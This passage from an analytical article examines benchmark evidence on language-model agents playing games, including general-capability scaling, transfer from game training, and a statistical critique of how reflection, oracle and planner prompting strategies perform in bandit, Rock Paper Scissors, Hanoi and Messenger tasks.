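Results also vary within groups. On the hard version of a task about managing energy supplies, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 76% of the time and GPT-5 mini 12%, although GPT-5 mini did better on most navigation tasks. The researchers describe the six labels as diagnostic groupings, not a validated account of separate abilities. To validate them, researchers would need to show that scores on tasks within a group predict each other better than they predict scores in other groups. The tests also covered only the cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the profiles of the strongest models may differ.

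### The case for a single test

The strongest counterargument is that these exceptions are small compared with the general pattern. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in many models' scores on standard benchmarks. One of these, a sort of general capability, accounted for most of that variation. If that also holds for games, a researcher could find the game that tracks general capability most closely, test agents on it many times and skip the others.

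The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, turns the same idea into a scale. It gives each model a capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability, C, equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly its score rises as C increases beyond that point. Because the formula uses the same C for a model on every benchmark, the model's results on a few benchmarks predict its results on the others. The formula has no term for a model being unusually good at one kind of task. If such exceptions were large and common, a single scale would fit the data badly.

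BALROG also gives this view some support. Of the 12 models, the same five took the top five places in BabyAI, Crafter and Baba Is AI, so running any one of these games would have been enough to identify the leading group.

But the order within those five changed from game to game. The rank correlation between BabyAI and Baba Is AI falls from 0.69 across all 12 models to 0.3 among the top five, and the one between Crafter and Baba Is AI falls from 0.73 to 0.1. Some of the drop is noise, since the five were within three points of each other in Crafter. The rest is to be expected even with a strong common factor, as an invented example shows.

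Suppose that general capability varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a model's fit to a particular game adds or subtracts an independent amount with a standard deviation of 5. General capability then explains 80% of the variation in scores (100/125), and scores on any two games have a correlation of 0.8. If two models differ by 20 points in general capability, the weaker one scores higher in a given game about 0.2% of the time. If they differ by 2 points, it scores higher 39% of the time. Running more episodes of the same game would not lower that 39%, because each model's fit to the game stays the same. Averaging over ten different games would lower it to 19%.

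A single game can therefore separate strong models from weak ones but rank close rivals poorly, which matters to someone choosing between two leading models. Most analyses include a wide range of models, which makes the common factor look especially strong. BALROG's models, for example, range from one with 1 billion parameters to the best of its day. Researchers also have to run many games before they can find out which one best tracks general capability. Legg and Hutter accept that intelligence is a general factor behind many kinds of performance, and conclude that one can estimate it by measuring many kinds.

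### From games to other benchmarks

Game scores would be more useful if they also predicted performance on other tasks. *lmgame-Bench* tested 13 models on six games, then compared eight of the models' game rankings with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks. Rankings on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, correlated strongly with those on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Tetris and 2048 correlated with tests of pattern recognition, Candy Crush with coding, and Ace Attorney with a language test. The researchers left Super Mario Bros. out of the main comparison because its scores varied so much between runs.

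These links are plausible, but eight models is a small sample. A rank correlation across eight models must exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and comparing five games with 20 benchmarks produces 100 correlations, some of which could pass that threshold by chance. Differences in general capability would also produce many positive correlations on their own, so a link between Sokoban and mathematics does not show that the two share a specific skill.

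The researchers also tried to predict each game's ranking from rankings in five areas: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.93 for Sokoban, but only 0.30 for Super Mario Bros. and 0.25 for 2048. This test is lenient because the researchers fitted five weights and a constant to eight models, then checked the predictions on the same eight. When they replaced language and physics with general knowledge and puzzles, the correlation for 2048 rose from 0.25 to 0.73. The weights are therefore weak evidence of what each game requires. A better test would fit the weights on some models and predict the rankings of others.

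### Whether practice in one game helps elsewhere

Sokoban and mathematics scores can rise together across models even if neither skill helps with the other, because larger models with better training tend to be better at both. To test whether learning a game improves other skills, researchers can train one model on the game and check what else improves.

*lmgame-Bench* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either a simplified Sokoban with one box or a simplified Tetris with a board four squares wide and two kinds of block. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

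| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same size of board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two kinds of block | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, drawn as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop, simulated online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
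| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD, writing database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban helped with one-block Tetris. It also helped with Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, but only when the puzzle was laid out in symbols instead of sentences. Models that scored higher at Sokoban also tended to score higher at mathematics and coding, but training on Sokoban improved neither, and the score for database queries fell. Training only on GSM8K math problems did little or nothing for Sokoban.

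Some of the gains may come from learning the reply format. In the table, the model had to write its thoughts between special markers before acting, which it initially did badly. Without that requirement, the untrained model solved 21.1% of the Sokoban puzzles, not far below the 24.2% it reached after training. In WebShop it scored 37.9%, about twice the trained model's 19.1%. The *lmgame-Bench* team raises this problem in its slides and responds that the trained model beat the untrained one in either format on the grid version of Blocksworld. The trained model scored 29.5% there, against 9.0% and 12.8% for the untrained model in the two formats, so it did learn something beyond the format. The WebShop result is weaker evidence. When neither model had to write out its thoughts, versions trained on Sokoban beat the untrained model in WebShop by only 4 to 6 points.

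Two games may be too few to teach anything general. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 tasks at once, including puzzles, mazes, dungeon games and small arcade games. The model played 1,024 episodes for each of 100 updates. Its average return on new instances of the same tasks rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then tested the model on problems outside the games.

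| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, generated reasoning problems | 56.04 | 63.48 | +7.44 (6.55 to 8.34) |
| MathArena, mathematics competitions | 78.55 | 78.42 | −0.14 (−2.46 to 2.19) |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 9.60 | 7.20 | −2.40 (−4.80 to 0.00) |
| SWE-bench Pro, harder software repair | 7.99 | 8.85 | +0.87 (−1.56 to 3.30) |

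Training on games clearly helped with Reasoning Gym and made no clear difference elsewhere. Eight of the 31 kinds of problem in Reasoning Gym are games, but the other 23 also improved, from 48.5% to 58.1% in a test with shorter answers. For comparison, copies of the model trained on 100 mathematics problems reached 62.29%, and copies trained on 100 coding problems reached 58.98%. Training on games did slightly better than training on mathematics when the model could write up to 32,768 tokens (pieces of text), but mathematics did better with limits of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens.

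The gain may come partly from finishing more answers within the length limit. The model ran out of room on 22.6% of the Reasoning Gym problems before training and 6.5% afterwards, and its average answer became about a third shorter. Reaching a conclusion sooner is useful, but it is a narrower skill than better reasoning. Training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this alone cannot explain why the game-trained model scored higher. Its lead was 1.19 points, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.02. That interval accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

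## How four prompting strategies did in four games

A prompting strategy changes how the software asks the model to think without changing the model's weights, so researchers can hold the model fixed and see whether the same strategy works best in every game. Wong and colleagues at Leiden University tested four strategies in four SmartPlay games: the bandit, Rock Paper Scissors, Hanoi with three disks, and the first level of Messenger. They used four open models, Llama3-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, DeepSeek-R1-14B and Llama3.3-70B (8B means 8 billion parameters). They ran each of the 64 combinations of model, game and strategy three times.

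### The strategies step by step

**Base** is the plain loop described earlier, in which the model M reads the prompt x and replies with an action:

a = M(x)

**Reflection** adds a call after every step. The model reads the play so far and writes a comment c on what went well or badly, and the software puts the comment into the next prompt:

a = M(x, c)

The idea comes from Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent writes its comment after a whole failed attempt and carries it into the next one. Commenting after every step lets the agent correct itself sooner, but it can also lead the model to draw a lesson from one unlucky pull.

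**Oracle** works between episodes. Despite its name, it has no inside knowledge of the game. It maintains a written set of rules of thumb, H, and tries to improve them:

1. Play with the rules H in the prompt and record the return, R(H).
2. Ask the model to rewrite the rules, which gives a changed set H′.
3. Play with H′ and record R(H′).
4. If R(H′) is higher than R(H), replace H with H′. Otherwise keep H.
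5. Go back to step 2.

This is the simplest form of evolution, in which one parent competes against one mutated child. The result is only as reliable as the returns. In the earlier bandit example, the machines pay off 70% and 40% of the time. Suppose the new rules lead the agent to choose the better machine four more times per episode, which adds 2.4 points to its return on average. Luck alone gives the difference between two episodes a standard deviation of about 9 points, so comparing one episode of each would reject the better rules about 40% of the time. Hanoi involves no luck of this kind, so only the model's own inconsistency can make the comparison unreliable.

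With **Planner**, the model generates sequences of up to three actions before the agent acts, predicts the result of each and recommends the most promising. No simulator checks the predictions, so if the model wrongly predicts where a disk will end up, the plan will contain the same error.

Wong and colleagues never tested Oracle or Planner without Reflection, so the effect of either one has to be measured against Reflection alone as well as against Base. Below, "Oracle" and "Planner" each mean that strategy combined with Reflection.

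### A different leader in each game

The table gives the median of three runs for Llama3.3-70B, the largest model. The last column gives the average scores of the three experienced people who played for SmartPlay. As in SmartPlay, the first two games are scored by the number of best choices out of 50, Hanoi by the number of disks on the last rod, and Messenger by reward.

| Game | Base | Reflection | Reflection + Oracle | Reflection + Planner | People |
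|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 41.70 | 41.50 | 44 | 40 | 45 |
| Rock Paper Scissors | 22.20 | 26.80 | 29 | 30 | 43 |
| Hanoi | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Messenger | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Each strategy comes first or ties for first in at least one game. Oracle leads in the bandit, Planner in Rock Paper Scissors and Reflection in Messenger, while Base and Oracle tie for first in Hanoi. A researcher who had tested only Rock Paper Scissors would have recommended Planner, which is last or joint last in the other three games. They would also have concluded that any extra thinking helps, since Oracle, Planner and Reflection all beat Base there.

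The pattern was different for Llama3-8B. In the bandit, Base did best, with a median score of 40.35, and Planner lowered it to 34.00. In Rock Paper Scissors, Oracle raised the score from about 17 to 26.00. In Messenger, Planner raised the score from −0.15 to 0.00, although it had lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score by more than a point. In Hanoi, the small model placed 0.2 or 0.3 disks on average in its Base runs, while its runs with the longer prompts ended with between 0 and 2.

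Wong and colleagues conclude from results like these that elaborate prompting mainly helps small models in the harder games, hurts them in simple ones, and can close the gap to a larger model. The last claim needs some care. In Rock Paper Scissors, Llama3-8B with Oracle did score higher than plain Llama3.3-70B, 26.00 to 22.20, but its three runs scored 12, 26 and 36, and the larger model reached 29 when it used Oracle too.

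### Too much exploration in the bandit

With Base, Llama3-8B chose the better machine about 81% of the time, apparently by following wins as they came.

The added calls encouraged the model to keep switching machines. Its reflections included the advice to "avoid pulling the same machine too frequently without exploring the other", and its plans proposed sequences such as machine 2, then machine 1, then machine 2 again. This standard advice about exploration is sensible for the first few pulls, but the model kept giving it after the history clearly showed which machine was better. Llama3-8B's share of best choices fell to 68% with Planner, and DeepSeek-R1-14B's fell from 82% to 64%.

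Wong and colleagues also blame the length of the prompt. It fills up with comments, rules and plans, and a small model may lose track of the short list of wins and losses that matters. Both explanations fit the transcripts. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text should do the same damage if length is the problem, while a short instruction to keep exploring should be enough to fix it if the advice is the problem. The study did not include either test. Reflection hardly hurt Llama3.3-70B, which fits the idea that larger models cope better with long prompts, but a larger model may also write better advice.

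Three-step planning cannot help much in this game. Pulling a machine does not change its odds, so imagining three pulls adds no information beyond the model's estimate of each machine.

### Reading an opponent in Rock Paper Scissors

The opponent in SmartPlay chooses rock, paper or scissors according to fixed, hidden probabilities. It doesn't respond to the agent, so the solution is much the same as in the bandit game, which is to find the best option and repeat it. Yet all three additions raised Llama3.3-70B's median here.

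One reason may be that Rock Paper Scissors gives the agent more feedback than a bandit game does. A bandit player learns only about the machine it pulled. After a round of Rock Paper Scissors, the agent also sees the opponent's choice, so it can work out what all three options would have earned. It never needs to play a bad option to learn about it, and a comment that sums up the opponent's habits is useful whatever the agent has been playing. Base seems to have made little use of this information. Random choice would find the best option about 16.7 times in 50, and Llama3-8B was at that level. Llama3.3-70B found it 22.20 times.

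With Planner, the larger model wrote that Paper had been winning because the opponent often chose Rock, which is the inference the game rewards. It added that it should be ready to switch to Scissors or Rock if the pattern of play suggested it. This readiness to switch, which Wong and colleagues count as a strength, is mostly a disadvantage against an opponent with fixed habits. It may help explain why the agent made 30 best choices when experienced people made 43.

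The smaller models often repeated the same move. In one episode, Llama3-8B played Paper in most rounds while the opponent kept choosing Scissors. Such repetition makes scores erratic because SmartPlay shuffles which option is best. An agent that always played Paper would score 50 when Paper was best and 0 otherwise, for an average of 16.7. Part of the spread from 12 to 36 in Llama3-8B's runs with Oracle could therefore come from repetition and luck rather than reasoning about the opponent.

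### Illegal moves in Hanoi

Most failures in Hanoi involved an illegal move. In a printed example, Mistral-Nemo-12B tried to move the largest disk from rod B onto the two smaller disks on rod C. The game returned −1 and left the disks where they were. One comment generated during reflection described placing a bigger disk on a smaller one as a common pitfall that had come up repeatedly, but this did not reliably stop the agent from making the mistake. As in SmartPlay's original tests, the models could recite the seven-move solution, but in play they typically moved disks back and forth until they had used all 30 moves.

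The rewards in Hanoi give agents little guidance. A legal move earns 0, an illegal one −1 and the finished puzzle 100. An agent that moves the smallest disk back and forth for the whole episode therefore gets a return of 0, the best available without solving the puzzle. Until some set of rules leads to a solution, Oracle's contest can select only for fewer illegal moves, so it doesn't penalize this behavior. Similarly, even a perfect three-move look-ahead by Planner cannot distinguish between legal sequences until the puzzle is within three moves of its end. Wong and colleagues found that agents with Planner had more trouble than others in reading the positions of the disks. They also ran altered versions of Hanoi to test whether sparse rewards or poor understanding of the rules is the main obstacle.

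This account explains why all the scores were low. It explains less well why the largest model's score fell from 2 to 1 with reflection. That drop is hard to interpret because the score counts the disks on the last rod, not the moves left to a solution. An agent that moves the two smaller disks to the last rod and leaves the largest on the first scores 2, but it still needs seven moves, as many as at the start, because it has to clear the last rod before the largest disk can go there. An agent that has the largest disk on the last rod and the other two stacked on the middle one scores 1 and needs only three moves. The scores therefore don't show whether Base or Reflection came closer to a solution.

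### Detours in Messenger

The agents had ten steps to finish a game of Messenger. Llama3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1-14B handled the manual's synonyms better than the two smaller models. Llama3.3-70B also wrote rules general enough to carry over to new episodes. One was to move towards anything described like a message, such as a "classified report". In one episode, Mistral-Nemo-12B misidentified an airplane as the goal, then correctly identified it as the enemy. It planned to go southwest towards the message but moved east into an enemy.

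Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse of Llama3.3-70B under Planner to caution. The agent planned wide detours around the enemy and ran out of steps. A short look-ahead could well cause this, because it shows the agent an enemy two steps away and the penalty for touching it, but not the reward from an object six steps away.

However, caution alone can't account for a score of −1. In the manual that Wu and colleagues print, the agent gets −1 for running into an enemy or for reaching the goal without the message. The manual lists no penalty for running out of time, and the results suggest that there was none. In a separate batch of ordinary games, Mistral-Nemo-12B with Base succeeded 7% of the time and hit an enemy 32% of the time. Counting the remaining plays as 0 gives an average of −0.25, close to the −0.20 in the main results, whereas counting them as −1 gives −0.86. So the runs that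 scored −1 must have ended with an enemy or at the goal too early, perhaps after a detour had kept the agent among moving objects for longer.

Llama3-8B scored exactly 0 in all three of its runs with Planner, which is better than its negative scores with Base. But an agent can score 0 by touching nothing for ten steps, so the improvement may not mean that the model got better at reaching its target. Avoiding contact raises the score of a model that otherwise collides with enemies but lowers the score of one that otherwise reaches its target.

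### From four games to nine abilities

Wong and colleagues also report how each strategy changed nine abilities, from planning to spatial reasoning. The method comes from Wu and colleagues. They first rescale each game so that the lowest possible score is 0 and the human baseline is 1:

s(g) = (score − minimum) / (human score − minimum)

Their appendix prints the top line the wrong way round, which would give a person 0, but their published results follow this version. The score for an ability c is then an average over games, weighted by the degree d to which each game requires that ability:

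p(c) = Σ d(c, g) × s(g) / Σ d(c, g), summed over the games g

Here is the calculation for planning, using Llama3.3-70B's medians:

| Game | Degree of planning | Base, rescaled | Planner, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 1 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Rock Paper Scissors | 1 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Hanoi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Messenger | 2 | 0.55 | 0 |
| **Planning score** | | **0.65** | **0.37** |

Telling the model to plan appears to have lowered its planning score by 0.28. Wong and colleagues report a smaller drop of about 0.15, and averaging the three runs instead of taking their median gives a drop of about 0.13. More than half of the drop in the table comes from Messenger, where the three runs scored −1, −1 and 1. If one of the two losing runs had scored 1, the median would have been 1, and the planning score with Planner would have been 0.66, slightly above Base.

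The weights are also a problem. A degree of 1 usually means that a game requires little or none of the ability, but the formula still counts the game. For spatial reasoning, the bandit, Rock Paper Scissors and Hanoi each have a degree of 1, and Messenger has 2. Three-fifths of the weight in the spatial reasoning score therefore goes to games that need no spatial reasoning by SmartPlay's own definition, and an agent could raise its score by playing Rock Paper Scissors better.

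Four games also cannot support nine separate findings. Each ability score combines the same four game scores, and the scores for reasoning and planning combine them in the same proportions. The study left out Crafter and Minecraft, the only games with the top degree for five of the nine abilities: long text, generalisation, learning from interactions, error handling and spatial reasoning. The degrees for Messenger also describe its second and third levels, but Wong and colleagues used only the first, which demands less reasoning. The ability scores add no evidence beyond the game scores and make it harder to see where the evidence came from.

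### Which reversals survive

With only three runs of each strategy, chance alone can make one strategy look better than another. If two strategies are equally good, their six results can be ordered in 20 equally likely ways, counting only which strategy each result belongs to. In two of these orderings, every result from one strategy is higher than every result from the other, so complete separation happens by chance about one time in ten. For one model, comparing six pairs of strategies in four games gives 24 comparisons, so two or three should show complete separation even if no strategy had any effect.

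Wong and colleagues report the results of all three runs, as the lowest, middle and highest. The next table compares Base with Planner wherever they give all three results for both strategies in their discussion.

| Game | Model | Base runs | Planner runs | Planner compared with Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Llama3-8B | 37.45, 40.35, 41.65 | 30, 34, 35 | Lower in every run |
| Bandit | DeepSeek-R1-14B | 40.55, 41, 41.40 | 29, 32.05, 33 | Lower in every run |
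| Rock Paper Scissors | Llama3.3-70B | 21.55, 22.20, 25.05 | 27, 30, 37 | Higher in every run |
| Hanoi | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | Overlap |
| Hanoi | Llama3.3-70B | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | Overlap |
| Messenger | Llama3-8B | −0.45, −0.15, −0.15 | 0, 0, 0 | Higher in every run |
| Messenger | Mistral-Nemo-12B | −0.20, −0.20, −0.15 | −1, 1, 1 | Overlap |
| Messenger | DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.40, 1, 1 | Overlap |
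| Messenger | Llama3.3-70B | −0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −1, −1, 1 | Overlap |

The most striking contrast in the study fails this check because it depends on a single result. In Messenger, Mistral-Nemo-12B's reported score rises from −0.20 to 1 with Planner, while Llama3.3-70B's falls from 0.10 to −1. Each model had three Planner runs. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 1 twice and −1 once, and Llama3.3-70B scored 1 once and −1 twice.

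Nearly all the entries in the Planner column are whole numbers, while most Base scores look like averages over many episodes. A median of 41.70, for instance, fits an average over 20 plays of the bandit. All eight of Llama3.3-70B's medians with Oracle or Planner are also whole numbers. We would expect this if most of these runs were scored on a single episode, though DeepSeek-R1-14B's 32.05 and 0.40 can't have been. If so, the longer strategies would show wide ranges even if they made play no less stable, because the score from one episode varies more than an average of 20. Wong and colleagues take the wide ranges as a sign that advanced prompting is itself unstable. Comparing the strategies over equal numbers of episodes would show how much of the spread comes from the prompting.

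Two reversals in the ranking of strategies between games hold up across runs. With Llama3.3-70B, every Reflection run beat every Base run in Rock Paper Scissors and Messenger, and every Reflection run scored below every Base run in Hanoi. No other pair of strategies reverses this consistently for that model. If reflection made no difference, the chance of all runs of one strategy beating all runs of the other in at least three of the four games would be about 0.4%, or roughly 2% after allowing for the six possible pairs of strategies. With Llama3-8B, Planner scored below Base in every bandit run and above it in every Messenger run.

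Both findings come with reservations. The Hanoi evidence for the first depends on a score that does not track distance from the solution, and the Messenger evidence for the second may reflect an agent that merely avoided danger. The best-supported result is that Planner did harm in the bandit, since this appears in two models and the transcripts show how it happened. The clearest benefit was in Rock Paper Scissors.

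Two of the published medians also differ between the text and the table of results. For Llama3-8B with Base in Rock Paper Scissors, the text has 16.50 and the table has 17.15. For Llama3.3-70B with Reflection in Hanoi, the table has 1.00, but the text has 0.70 with a range of 1.00 to 1.80, which is impossible because a median can't lie below its range. Most likely, the median and the minimum were swapped in the text. Neither discrepancy changes which strategy leads.

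The models were modest even for 2025. Wu and colleagues had already tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with a simple request to think step by step, and it scored 45.09 in the bandit, 39.25 in Rock Paper Scissors, 2.5 in Hanoi and 0.8 in the first level of Messenger. Those scores are higher than Llama3.3-70B's medians with any of the four strategies, so in these games the model could matter more than the prompt. Hanoi has since become much easier for language models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of increasingly long Hanoi problems without any added planning method, which leaves less room for a prompting strategy to help.

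## How changing a game changes which strategy wins

The bandit, Hanoi and Messenger differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish which difference makes a strategy work in one game and fail in another. A cleaner test keeps the same model and modifies a game. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025) did this with Hanoi and Messenger in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, another version of the same paper. They used Mistral-Nemo-12B throughout and added a player that chooses moves at random.

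### The order of strategies in two-disk Hanoi

The experiment altered Hanoi in three ways. Removing a disk cuts the shortest solution from seven moves to three. Some versions list the legal moves in each observation. Some also shape the reward, so that a legal move earns 1 instead of 0 and an illegal move earns −2 instead of −1, while solving the puzzle still earns 100. The table gives the percentage of two-disk plays that each player solved. As before, Oracle and Planner include Reflection.

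| Player | No aids | Reward shaped | Legal moves shown | Both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 16 | 44 | 44 |
| Reflection | 20 | 30 | 66 | 70 |
| Oracle | 42 | 42 | 68 | 52 |
| Planner | 26 | 10 | 52 | 25 |
| Random play | 32 | 34 | 56 | 42 |

Wong and colleagues ran each version five times. SmartPlay recommends ten episodes per run for Hanoi, which would make 50 plays per cell. All the percentages are multiples of two, as 50 plays would produce, except Planner's 25%, which would fit 40 plays. The standard error of a success rate p over n plays is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 7 percentage points for a rate of 42% over 50 plays.

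Oracle led Reflection by 22 points (standard error 9) without aids but trailed it by 18 points (standard error 10) with both aids. Reflection's lead could be luck, but the 40-point shift between the two conditions is about three times its standard error of 13. A shift that large would occur by chance about once in 400 times for a pair of strategies picked in advance, or once in 70 after allowing for the six possible pairs.

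The list of legal moves probably changed the ranking more than the shaped reward did. Averaged over both reward schemes, Oracle led by 17 points without the list and Reflection led by 8 with it, a shift of 25 points with a standard error of 9. Shaping moved the gap by 15 points, with the same standard error. Perhaps Oracle's rules of thumb helped the model find legal moves, and the list made those rules redundant. This is a guess, because Oracle made only slightly fewer illegal moves than Reflection in the unaided game (66.9% versus 69.9%).

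The table may also contain an error. Oracle's goal rate, disks placed and illegal moves are the same without aids as with shaping, down to a tenth of a percentage point. Two separate sets of plays would rarely match so closely, so one column may be a copying mistake. If the unaided figure is wrong, the evidence for a change of leader is much weaker.

Shaping had its clearest effect on Planner, whose success rate fell from 26% to 10% without the list and from 52% to 25% with it, an average drop of about 21 points with a standard error of 6. An agent now earns 30 points for aimlessly moving the small disk back and forth for 30 moves, and a planner that adds up predicted rewards might settle for that. However, Planner's share of illegal moves also rose, which this doesn't explain.

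In reinforcement learning, shaped rewards change the agent through training, but here the agent only sees them as numbers in its prompt. Raising the penalty for an illegal move from −1 to −2 gives it little new information, whereas with a list of legal moves, it no longer has to work out which moves are allowed.

### Random play as a baseline

The random player picks one of Hanoi's six moves at each step, including illegal ones. It uses neither the rewards nor the list, so its true success rate must be the same in all four columns. Its results still range from 32% to 56%, which shows how much luck can affect a success rate measured over 50 plays. Calculating the probabilities of the nine positions through 30 random moves gives a true rate of about 44%, close to the random player's average of 41%.

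Without the aids, Oracle's 42% was far above Base's 2% but only level with random play, and Reflection and Planner did worse than random play. With both aids, Reflection's 70% was clearly above random play's 44%, while Base was level with random play and Planner was still below it.

A model can do worse than chance by repeating itself. Wong and colleagues saw agents retry failed moves and undo moves they had just made. In a puzzle with nine positions, random moves often reach the solution, so an agent stuck in a loop does worse than a random player. Stronger models also loop, as Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) found in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play Hanoi one move at a time, with the full history in the prompt. Both models began to fail with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution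 at once, and the failures coincided with loops. As the number of disks grew, their choices became less like the best moves and less like random ones. Su and colleagues ran each test once, so the exact number of disks at which the models start to fail is uncertain, but the pattern fits Base's result.

Reflection and Oracle may therefore have helped partly by making the model vary its moves rather than by improving its plans. Adding an occasional random move to Base would test this. If Base then solved as many puzzles as Oracle, the benefit would not require insight into the game.

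Once the agent can see the legal moves, it also needs a tougher baseline, a player that picks at random from the list. By the same kind of calculation, this player would solve the two-disk puzzle within 30 moves about 78% of the time. The leading strategy changed, but no strategy beat this baseline, even with both aids. Agents shown the list still chose illegal moves 40% to 73% of the time, depending on the strategy and reward.

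The random player's results also show a problem with the count of illegal moves. Su and colleagues point out that every Hanoi position has two or three legal moves, so a random choice among six should be illegal between half and two-thirds of the time. In the three-disk game, the reported share of illegal moves in random play is 69% to 70% in all four versions, which is too high to be chance over thousands of moves. Either the player did not choose evenly among the six moves, or the percentage measures something other than the share of illegal moves. Comparisons between strategies may still hold, but the absolute percentages are doubtful.

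### Why the three-disk game ranks nobody

With three disks and no aids, no strategy solved the puzzle, while random play solved it once in 50 plays. Across all four versions, the strategies solved it six times in about 800 plays, and random play solved it four times in 200. These solve rates are too low to rank the strategies, so any ranking has to rely on partial measures.

| Player | Disks on last rod, no aids | Illegal moves, no aids (%) | Disks on last rod, legal moves shown | Illegal moves, legal moves shown (%) |
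|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.2 | 79.4 | 1.1 | 56.3 |
| Reflection | 0.6 | 74.1 | 0.8 | 61.3 |
| Oracle | 0.7 | 74.1 | 1.0 | 62.8 |
| Planner | 0.4 | 76.3 | 0.9 | 77.4 |
| Random play | 0.9 | 69.7 | 0.9 | 68.9 |

Without aids, random play beat every strategy on both measures. When the agent could see the legal moves, Base went from last place among the strategies to first on both. Its lead in disks is small, and the number of disks on the last rod is a poor guide to progress, but its illegal moves fell sharply. Wong and colleagues suggest that the agent overlooks the list in a long prompt, which fits Base's success because Base has the shortest prompt. The two-disk results are evidence against this explanation, because Reflection made fewer illegal moves than Base with the list (44.3% versus 50.1%).

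Shortening the solution made the puzzle easier, even for the random player. Removing a disk also cuts the number of possible positions from 27 to nine, which makes random moves more likely to solve the puzzle. Part of the improvement from three disks to two therefore comes from the puzzle being smaller, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of a shorter plan.

### Legal moves in chess

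Chess tests differ in how they give the model its legal moves. *AutoHarness* (2026) removed the list of valid moves that its chess game originally showed under the board. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) let the model request the list before moving. They found that scores varied widely with the conversation format and the prompt, and took this as a sign that the models' reasoning was not robust.

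In chess, most of the 44 ranked models could not consistently beat their main opponent, a player that picks legal moves at random. Models without special training in reasoning rarely lost by checkmate (2.8% of games on average). In 71.9% of games, they lost because they failed to give a valid action or move in time. A low score in such a test may therefore reflect trouble with rules and formats more than weak chess.

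Listing the legal moves can matter for training too. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B made no meaningful progress at chess unless the prompt contained the legal moves. They also learned much less when the moves were in a different notation. The paper compared training setups rather than prompting strategies, so its results support the importance of the list but not the change in the ranking of strategies found in Hanoi.

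### Pickups and deliveries in Messenger

For Messenger, Wong and colleagues removed the synonyms, so that the manual and the observations used the same names for objects. They also shaped the reward, giving 0.5 for each step towards the message and for each step towards the goal while carrying it. They raised the reward for picking up the message from 1 to 10, and for delivering it from 1 to 50. Unlike the shaped reward in Hanoi, which only rewarded obeying the rules, this one rewarded progress.

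The table gives the percentage of plays in which each player picked up the message, reached the goal or hit an enemy. In the unchanged game, each player's pickup and goal percentages are equal, so they share a column.

| Player | Pickups and goals, unchanged | Pickups, shaped | Pickups, shaped, no synonyms | Goals, shaped | Goals, shaped, no synonyms | Collisions, shaped | Collisions, shaped, no synonyms |
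|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.0 | 21.5 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| Reflection | 2.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Oracle | 5.1 | 16.4 | 18.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 32.3 | 25.5 |
| Planner | 7.8 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 43.5 | 27.5 |
| Random play | 5.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 27.0 | 20.0 |

Most of the strategies' results are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 plays per cell, and the random player's are whole points, which suggests 100. Assuming those counts, which strategy looks best depends on the measure. With shaping alone, Planner picked up the message more often than Reflection, by 11 points (standard error 4), but it also hit an enemy more often, by 16 points (standard error 5). Planner therefore looks better on pickups and Reflection on collisions. The two differ by one point on goals, which is well within chance.

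With both changes, Planner's pickups rose from 7.8% to 47%, but its goal rate rose only 0.7 points, from 7.8% to 8.5%, with a standard error of almost 3 points. Wong and colleagues conclude that shaping raises pickups for every method without improving goal attainment. The results for random play make the claim about pickups doubtful. Random play can't respond to a reward, yet its pickups rose from 5% to 19% with shaping, and from 2% to 12% in the versions without synonyms. Luck is very unlikely to explain both rises, so something else about the game or the counting must have changed along with the reward. The pickup and goal figures also suggest a difference in counting, because they were identical in the unchanged game, while with shaping most pickups did not lead to a delivery.

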